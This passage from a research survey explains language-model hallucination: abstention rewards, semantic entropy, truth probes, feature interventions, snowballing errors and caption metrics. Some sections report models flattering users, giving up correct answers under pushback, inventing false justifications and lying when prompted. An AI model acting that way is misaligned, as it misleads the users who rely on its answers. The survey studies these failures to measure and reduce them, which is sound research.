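The two-way reward produced the most accurate models, which would rank first on an accuracy leaderboard, but they almost never abstained. With the three-way reward, Llama was about 6 points less accurate than with the two-way reward, but its rate of false answers was about 43 points lower. This is the clearest evidence for the incentive account, because only the reward differed between models with the same starting point and training method.

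Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels made Llama abstain less selectively than the three-way reward did. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed its label to "I don't know" if none was right. Llama abstained about as often with either method, but fine-tuning led to fewer correct answers and more false ones.

Even with the three-way reward, about 40 per cent of each model's answers were wrong, excluding abstentions. Both models are also small, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the leading commercial models would improve.

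This kind of training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only false answers and abstentions. Abstaining then has a positive advantage in nearly all of them, and the model may stop attempting questions it could have learned to answer. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help within such a group, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. With rewards of −0.9 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, the advantages are still +1 and −1. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so the group can't train the model to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also deals with this kind of collapse.

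One response is to vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, as *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does for models that search for information. Leaving aside some adjustments, if a model succeeds on 30 per cent of its attempts at a question, the reward for abstaining is 0.7 and the expected reward for answering is 0.3. If it succeeds on 80 per cent, the reward for abstaining is only 0.2. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining to keep the model from abstaining every time.

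*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and rewards them for stating it accurately. This would let each user decide which answers to discard, so that training doesn't have to fix one threshold for everybody.

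## Can a model tell when it does not know?

Kalai and colleagues used a consistency check, which showed that a model's repeated answers contain some evidence of when it does not know the answer. Researchers have looked for such evidence in repeated answers and in models' internal activity, and measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect confidence score has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has an AUROC of 0.5.

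AUROC can differ greatly between two models that are equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Suppose Models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A is the constant-confidence example from Yona and colleagues, and Model B is invented for comparison.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% on all 100 answers | 90% on 50 answers, 30% on the other 50 |
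| Right answers | 60 of 100 | 45 of the first 50, 15 of the other 50 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Model B's 60 right and 40 wrong answers can be paired in 60 × 40, or 2,400, ways. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, and the two are tied in 750. Counting each tie as half gives 1,950 / 2,400, or 0.81. A user who ignores Model B's low-confidence answers avoids 35 of the 40 errors but loses 15 of the 60 right answers, whereas a user of Model A can only accept or reject all of its answers.

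Psychologists who study this ability in people call it metacognitive sensitivity. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that some studies describe behaviour resembling self-monitoring, while others conclude that models are still far from giving useful confidence judgements.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues concentrate on answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that sampling again is likely to produce a different answer. They call these confabulations. Their method for detecting them has three steps:

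1. Sample ten answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model reads the question with two of the answers and judges whether each implies the other. If both do, they go in the same group.
3. Add up the probability of each group and calculate the entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over more groups.

If p(c) is the share of probability in group c, then

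semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

One of their questions is about the target of the drug sotorasib. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes names KRAS G12D instead. Suppose we sampled ten answers and got the following.

| Meaning | Typical wordings | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | "KRAS G12C"; "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" | 6 | 0.6 |
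| KRAS G12D | "KRAS G12D"; "The drug acts on KRAS G12D" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Another protein | "EGFR" | 1 | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same, and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. If entropy were calculated over exact wordings, ten different paraphrases of "Paris" would also give 2.30.

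This example uses the simpler version of the method, which counts answers. The main version weights each answer by the probabilities the model gave its tokens. Both perform about equally well, and the simpler one works even when a company doesn't reveal those probabilities.

The method can also group answers wrongly. When asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, Llama 2 answered 1998 in one sample and 1 October 1998 in two. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

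Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether its main answer was true.

The method can't detect an error that a model repeats every time, such as a misconception it learned from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that low entropy means an answer is true.

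### Probes inside the model

Sampling ten answers also takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that takes less, estimating semantic entropy from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers while the model stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a "truth direction" if true and false statements fall at different positions along it.

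According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71 to 83 per cent. Later probes could predict from the question alone whether the model was likely to hallucinate.

But a probe may learn something specific to its training questions. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested probes across ten datasets. Most did better than chance on datasets they had not been trained on, but a method that used only the model's output probabilities achieved most of the same improvement over chance. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that combining several probes didn't make them transfer reliably.

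*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but they nearly always failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction.

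A single probe trained on all these domains performed well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two. Such a probe can therefore fail to transfer to another domain even if a general direction exists. The general direction may play little part in producing answers, though. Pushing activations along it slightly worsened the model's performance, while pushing them along specialised directions improved it.

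These experiments mostly used prepared statements or deliberate lies, which differ from a model's own mistaken guesses. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) partly confirmed the earlier findings in two open models but found that probes still had difficulty with text that models had written themselves. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) varied task difficulty within the same subject area and found probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed. A developer who wants to use a probe in a chatbot therefore has to test it on the kind of questions users will ask.

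### Familiar names and the default refusal

A probe can show that activations contain information about errors, but not whether the model uses that information. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Ferrando et al. (2024) found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other entity. By changing activations along these directions, they could make the model decline to answer questions about entities it knew.

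In 2025 Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns they could match to concepts such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They then gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. In a chat, the model replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about his sport with "pickleball".

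The features that promote the apology appear to be active by default in any chat. When a name is familiar, other features suppress them and the model answers. For Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by switching features on and off. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model stopped refusing and named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model's reply sometimes suggested doubt.

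They also found the same mechanism behind an error the model made without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question as well.

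The model probably recognised Karpathy's name and treated this as a sign that it knew the answer. This would also help explain why a model gives a wrong founding year for a famous institution but might decline a question about an obscure one.

The interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they don't explain the whole behaviour. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

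### Errors that resemble knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago can use that association, through much the same internal process, to answer correctly where he studied or to claim wrongly that he was born there.

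Researchers gave two small open models 12,293 sentences to complete, each about a fact from Wikidata. To measure how much an answer depended on the person or thing named in the sentence, they blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, except the refusal figures, which come from a separate experiment in which they trained a model to decline one kind of question while keeping its correct answers.

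| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of detection methods | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Declined after refusal training | 33% | 82% |

Associated errors were only 16 per cent of the total, but were concentrated among popular subjects. Llama 3 made them on 14 per cent of questions in the most popular group and 1 per cent in the least popular. Since people often ask chatbots about well-known subjects, the overall figures probably understate how often such errors occur in everyday use.

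Part of the similarity between associated errors and right answers follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the categories. But they also found the similarity in tests that didn't block the flow of information from the name, and the definition alone doesn't easily explain the detection results.

A model may also confidently give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reported such cases and found that existing methods did little to prevent them. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the prompt without changing the question's meaning. Some of the changed prompts produced wrong answers, including confident ones.

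To check that the model had the knowledge, researchers adjusted its activations to encourage correct answers. This removed up to 22 per cent of the errors on questions it had previously answered correctly, but less than 8 per cent of errors on questions it had consistently got wrong. Methods that reduced errors well on average worked disproportionately badly on confident errors. A confident answer can therefore still be wrong, although low confidence is useful evidence of an error.

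"Confession" training provides further evidence against reliable self-knowledge. In a 2025 study cited by Yona and colleagues, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to admit to intentional safety violations, but the models didn't learn to admit to hallucinations in the same way. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't be trained to report an error it doesn't represent internally. This is plausible for associated errors, but it can't be the full explanation, because semantic entropy shows that models carry a signal about many arbitrary errors. The training may not have taught the models to use that signal.

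### The price of a low error rate

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that AUROC values for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Many of the models behind these values, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. To show what such values mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25 per cent of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71.

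They then made the simulated model abstain whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Lowering the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the right answers. For every 100 questions, the model gave about 36 right answers instead of 75, gave 5 wrong ones and declined to answer 59. About 12 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong, because the 5 per cent target is a share of all questions, including those it declined.

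The better a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the fewer right answers it loses for the same reduction in errors. At an AUROC of 0.85, that reduction discards about 28 per cent of the right answers, and the loss drops below 5 per cent only at 0.95 or above. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax" and suspect that models may never separate the two well enough to avoid it.

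The number of right answers lost depends on the shape of the two distributions, and commercial models may lose fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred AA-Omniscience questions than its predecessor, and only one fewer right answer. The predecessor was right on 56 questions in a hundred, so it was wrong on at most 44, and the newer model must have avoided nearly 40 per cent of those errors. With the distributions in the simulation, avoiding that many errors would have meant withholding about one right answer in eight, whereas the newer model's total fell by only one in 56. The newer model may also have learned more facts, in which case new right answers would have offset some of those it withheld. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat 52 per cent as a general rule.

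### Hedging instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should give its doubtful answers and state its doubt, so that the wording matches its internal confidence. They call this faithful uncertainty. Internal confidence in an answer A is the share of k repeated answers that don't contradict it:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / k

They compare this with decisiveness, dec(A), the probability that a reader would give the claim on the basis of its wording alone. For a reply with several claims,

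faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Suppose a model states flatly that someone was born on 3 July, but six of ten further answers give other dates, so its internal confidence is 0.4. If a reader takes the flat statement to mean a probability of 0.95, the faithfulness score is 0.45. If the model had replied "possibly 3 July, but I'm far from sure", the reader might take that to mean 0.4, and the score would be 1.

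Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure that weights each level of confidence equally, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence. Yona and colleagues consider matching wording to confidence more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model only has to report its own state and doesn't have to determine whether that state matches the world.

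Part of the gain comes from redefining hallucinations as confident errors only, so that adding a hedge removes an answer from the count even if it is still wrong. If a model is right on 60 of 100 doubtful answers, hedging them all leaves 40 errors, and the reader still can't tell which they are. Hedging does have a benefit, though, because abstaining would have withheld 60 right answers, and stating all 100 as facts would have misled the reader 40 times. A hedged answer is valuable to someone who can check it, but it may be worth little more than an abstention to someone who can't, or to a program that just passes the answer on.

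Faithful wording also can't correct misleading internal confidence. The model trained by reinforcement learning to answer "3 July" every time never contradicts itself, so it can state the date as fact and get a perfect faithfulness score, even if the date is probably wrong. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that post-training can destroy useful signals of uncertainty and list preserving them as an open problem. They call the remaining confident errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can remove.

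One difficulty in teaching a model to hedge is that training examples are fixed, but the model's knowledge changes as it learns. An example that labels a fact as doubtful may be out of date by the time it is used in training, and the model may learn to sound unsure about obscure names regardless of its own confidence.

One objection is that work on hedging would take effort away from making models more knowledgeable. Yona and colleagues reply that the two goals are complementary and that companies already have strong reasons to pursue knowledge. Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without hedging the rest of the answer, and that their proposal doesn't cover creative writing. This makes hedging less intrusive, but it doesn't show that users would choose hedged answers or that companies would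 risk offering them.

The most direct objection to the pessimism of Yona and colleagues is that models may already represent the truth internally, and that better probes could extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that one representation covers every obscure fact. The general direction that Ying and colleagues found gives the objection some support, but they found it using prepared statements and lies, not guesses about obscure facts. If a birthday never appeared in the training data, a probe can't find it in the model, though it might still detect that the model is guessing.

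## Why do models contradict themselves or write nonsense?

A model may contradict an answer it gave recently, an earlier line of the same answer, or a document it has just received. It may also reverse a correct answer when a user objects, or fail to draw a simple conclusion from facts it has stored. These five failures have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another. Nonsense, such as endless repetition or strings of unrelated words, is much rarer and has other causes.

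### Different answers to the same question

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent to three possible birthdays for one person. Two independent samples agree with a probability of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345, so they disagree 65.5 per cent of the time even though the model hasn't changed. Semantic entropy and consistency checks both use this kind of disagreement.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, looked for self-contradiction in longer texts. They had ChatGPT write an encyclopedia-style description, then write each sentence again from the same starting point. In a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, the first version gave his date of birth as 15 August 1955 and the second gave the year as 1960. The two versions contradicted each other for 17.7 per cent of sentences. In 63.1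 per cent of the contradictory pairs, both versions were false.

A reader normally sees only one version, so 17.7 per cent is not how often readers see a contradiction. The figure was measured on a 2023 model and shouldn't be applied to current ones, though any model that samples from uncertain probabilities can still produce versions that contradict each other.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the answer can still depend on the question's wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models without random sampling on reworded factual and mathematical questions. They used two automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed with 92 to 98 per cent of the results.

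GPT-4.1 got 38.3 per cent of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording. Using each question's most common grade (right, wrong or not attempted) across all its wordings gave 38.4 per cent. The totals were close because gains and losses cancelled out. The most common grade differed from the original one for about 14 per cent of the questions, and about 30 per cent got at least two different grades.

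Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own rewordings before answering, and report that this helped six of the seven models they tried. GPT-4.1's right answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent with almost no additional errors. For GPT-3.5, however, right answers rose by 3 points and wrong answers by 29, so the main effect was fewer abstentions.

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, but none was fully consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of multiple-choice tests, found that only a minority of models kept the same choice across six wordings of the same question.

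Newer models still vary from run to run when the task is open-ended. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments ten times and asked for the main themes. For two lists with K₁ and K₂ themes, of which M match, they calculated

theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Churn averaged 0.765, which means that two lists of five themes would share only a little over one theme. It fell to 0.104 when an agent based its answer on saved categories instead of grouping the comments afresh each time. Two different lists of complaints may both be reasonable, so they are weaker evidence of error than two different birthdays for the same person. Bagal and colleagues also warn that a system can give consistent answers that are wrong.

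### Contradictions within one answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. Asked in a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

They trace the error to the first token. A model computes each token in a fixed number of steps, too few to test whether a large number is prime. But people usually say "yes" or "no" before they explain, and models learn to do the same. Once a wrong "No" is in the context, the most likely continuation is a reason why the number isn't prime, so the model invents one.

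The experiment used three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was right on about 40 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on about 17 per cent. ChatGPT later labelled 67 per cent of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 labelled 87 per cent of its own as false. Since the claims were false by design, a general tendency to answer "no" could account for some of these correct labels.

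When Zhang and colleagues told the models to work step by step, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10 per cent on the prime number questions and 30 per cent on the flight questions. Many leading models now reason before they answer, so this problem matters less than it did in 2023.

An early mistake can still distort the rest of a model's reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) examines 293 failed attempts at interactive visual puzzles by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models. The models usually formed a wrong belief in the first steps and then kept to it. In 74 per cent of the failures, the reasoning included a detail that wasn't in the screenshot, which made the picture seem to fit the belief. The sample contains only failures, so this figure doesn't show how often reasoning goes wrong in general.

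*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured whether one false claim makes the next more likely in ordinary long answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, 74 per cent of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80 per cent of those that followed an unsupported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 29 per cent and about 50 per cent. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims, but these were more tightly clustered.

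Clustering of errors doesn't prove that the first error caused the second, because both may concern an obscure part of the subject. Chakrabarti tried to test whether early errors cause later ones by adjusting token probabilities wherever the model diverged too far from a stronger one, which cut later unsupported claims by 35 to 74 per cent. But the adjustment also brings in the stronger model's knowledge, which could explain some of the improvement. The paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable is misleading, because on one of its tests the share of supported claims rose from 37 per cent in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75 per cent in the largest.

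### Giving way to an objection

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic asked five chatbots factual questions and replied to the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. Random sampling can't explain a rate this high, because the model was responding to the objection.

Post-training is a likely cause of models' tendency to agree with users. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. Training a model on such judgements rewards it for agreeing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

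Changing an answer after an objection is often sensible, because the user may know better. But a model should give up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a tester objects to every answer. If the model abandons half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, it gives up 40 right answers and only 10 wrong ones. A test that counts only reversals of right answers can't distinguish a model that gives in to everyone from one that is properly cautious about its weakest answers.

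Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent these reversals. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists signs that a model reasoning about a picture reversed its answer because of pressure rather than a second look at the image. For example, the model may reach the right answer and then switch to the user's answer without citing new visual evidence, or its description of the picture may shift towards what the user believes.

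A false premise in a user's question can have a similar effect, even if the user never objects to an answer. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a simulated user asks about something that isn't in the picture, refers to it as "it" in the next question, and then asks the model to reason about it. Models tended to follow the conversation rather than the image. The HalluHard benchmark, discussed below with web search, also measures errors that carry over from one turn to the next.

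The 98 per cent figure is too old to describe current chatbots. The 2026 work suggests that the problem persists in newer forms, but it doesn't give a comparable rate for the leading models.

### Contradicting a supplied document

A model summarising a diabetic patient's notes might add metformin, a common diabetes drug, even if the notes don't mention it, because it appears in so many similar records. A model can also write a false sentence using only words from the source, by combining details that belong to different people or dates.

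Testers usually check a summary claim by claim, as FActScore does for long answers, but they use the supplied document as the reference. Another method is to write questions based on the summary, answer them from the document, and check whether the answers match the summary. To find omissions, which both methods miss, testers have to start from the document and look for important points that the summary left out.

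The measured rates depend heavily on the documents being summarised. Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, publicly ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements. The best models scored around 1 per cent on its original set of short articles. When Vectara introduced longer, harder articles in November 2025, several leading reasoning models scored above 10 per cent.

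Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about a summarising tool in a seven-hospital system. The tool is built into Epic's patient-record software, which many hospitals use. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79 per cent of them as possible hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

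The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95 per cent of the claims in a validation set of only five summaries. If its error rate was the same elsewhere, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 15 per cent, depending on whether its mistakes were mostly false alarms or misses. Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated, but an automated flag is not enough to show that they are.

The same study also found the first kind of inconsistency. Only 37.9 per cent of 385 regenerated pairs of summaries had the same meaning. The summaries in the other pairs did not necessarily contradict each other, because one may include details that the other leaves out.

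On average, the tool used 5.8 per cent of the available notes, and the model may never have received the rest. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early version of Epic's tool that selected only certain types of notes and had a limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output combined. Fixing omissions caused by such limits requires different software, because a more truthful model still wouldn't receive the missing notes.

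Other medical studies report much lower rates. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in generated notes and found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent. They judged 44 per cent of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. In a Stanford pilot reported by TechTarget, reviewers of 100 summaries recorded a hallucination rate of 2 per cent and an inaccuracy rate of 20 per cent. Many of those inaccuracies would probably count as faithfulness errors under the definition used here, so the 2 per cent rate is lower partly because the pilot used a narrower label and partly because it tested a different tool.

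Doctors make mistakes in summaries too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness between the model's and the physicians'. But in a study at NYU Langone, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries, while senior physicians found more inaccuracies in them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Doctors may therefore edit a draft lightly because it reads well, even if it contains mistakes.

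### Facts in reverse, overlooked conditions and letter counting

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, with questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" It was right 79 per cent of the time. When they instead named the parent, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and asked for the child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time, a failure they called the reversal curse.

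The failure to recall facts in reverse follows from how pretraining works. When a text says "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", training raises the probability of her name after his, but does not directly raise the probability of his name after hers. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) also attributes the failure to learned associations that run in one direction. A model can easily infer the reverse if the sentence is in its context. The effect has weakened but not disappeared. Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures in recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were still disproportionately common on reversed questions, and that reasoning helped the models recall many of the facts.

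A model can also have every fact it needs and overlook the decisive one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because that is the usual advice for short distances in text, even though the car needs to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, a Gemini model got 3.6 per cent wrong, GPT 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek 36.4 per cent.

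In a second test, models had to choose between two scientists after reading a biography that fitted both except for one fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent, and models made many of the errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues also present a mathematical account in which the model follows the more common association. This account assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, so it describes this failure better than it predicts when a model will avoid it.

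Models miscount letters because they receive text as tokens, which often contain several letters. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Each token reaches the model as a number, and the number for EEP doesn't show that it contains two Es. To count the letters, the model must have learned each token's spelling from other text and must then add up the letters across tokens. A reasoning model can avoid this difficulty by first writing the word one letter at a time, which makes each letter a separate token. DeepSeek-R1 counted letters reliably this way. The older failures are therefore still evidence about models that answer immediately, but much weaker evidence about models that reason first.

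### Loops, strange tokens and faulty servers

Current models rarely write ungrammatical or meaningless text, because nearly every sentence in their training data is an example of how grammar works. The data contains billions of examples of a verb following its subject, but may mention a particular person's birthday only once or never. Models write nonsense when something disrupts the way they usually choose tokens.

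One exception is repetition. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that each time GPT-2 repeated a phrase, it became more likely to repeat it again. A phrase with a 90 per cent chance of recurring after each repetition will repeat nine more times on average, and at 99 per cent it will repeat 99 more times. Always choosing the most likely token makes these loops hard to escape, so the researchers proposed sampling from a small group of likely tokens instead. Loops are now uncommon in commercial chatbots, but the instructions for Qwen3, released in 2025, still warn that always choosing the most likely token can cause endless repetition.

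Tokens that the model hardly saw in training are another exception. Developers choose the list of tokens before they train the model, sometimes using different text. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token, and it output "distribute". The name had probably been common in the text used to build the token list but almost absent from the training data, so the model never learned how to process it. Sander Land and Max Bartolo found similar tokens in many other models in 2024. Any new token list can introduce such tokens, though users seldom type them by accident.

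The most obvious nonsense has come from faults in the software that runs a finished model. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users long strings of unrelated words. OpenAI traced this to a change meant to improve the service, which made certain groups of graphics chips miscalculate when the model chose its next token. In August and September 2025, some of Claude's answers to English questions contained stray Thai or Chinese characters. In its postmortem, Anthropic attributed this to a misconfigured server that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear.

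In both cases the trained model was intact, and the companies restored normal answers by repairing the software around it. Such repairs can't fix an invented birthday, because the model produces it even when the hardware and software are working correctly.

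## How are captions checked for objects that are not there?

A caption that mentions an absent object is unfaithful to the picture, but the usual caption scores can miss the error because they compare the caption's wording with captions that people wrote for the same picture. One such score, CIDEr, gave 0.87 to the caption that put a woman on a nonexistent bench, but only 0.54 to another system's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone". Rohrbach and colleagues found that training a system to maximise CIDEr could increase such errors. In one system, the share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent.

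### Matching words against labels

They proposed a different measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It uses MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked objects from 80 categories, such as person, dog and dining table. A program splits each caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and matches the words to the categories using a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. The program treats "hot dog" as one item so that it doesn't also count a dog.

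It then looks for each object in the photograph's labels and in captions that people wrote for it. Either source alone would cause false alarms. Annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, which a caption may reasonably call "table", and people who write captions leave many objects out. There are two scores:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

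Suppose three captions mention 4, 3 and 5 objects, of which 1, 0 and 2 are absent from the images. Three of the 12 mentioned objects are absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 25 per cent. Two of the three captions mention an absent object, so CHAIRₛ is 67 per cent. A figure labelled only "the CHAIR score" is therefore hard to interpret.

The systems of 2018 wrote one short sentence per picture, and about 5 to 13 per cent of the objects they mentioned were absent. Researchers now usually ask for much more text. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, ran CHAIR on six open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Their results imply that CHAIR flagged 15 to 26 per cent of the objects mentioned as absent. Longer captions lead to more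 errors, so the newer models aren't necessarily worse at recognising objects.

### Why short captions score well

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the open model mPLUG-Owl for "a short caption" of each picture and then for "a brief description". The descriptions were nearly three times as long as the captions, and the share that mentioned an object not in the picture rose from 25 to 77 per cent. InstructBLIP, the model with the best scores, also wrote the shortest captions. A model could get a perfect score by writing only "a person" under every picture of a person.

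Objects mentioned late in a caption are more likely to be absent from the picture. Chen and colleagues used only an object's position in the caption to predict whether CHAIR would flag it. Their predictions had an average AUROC of 0.81, about the same as the best of seven detection methods that used the models' output probabilities or internal signals.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, added a measure of how much a caption includes:

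coverage = present objects mentioned / all objects present

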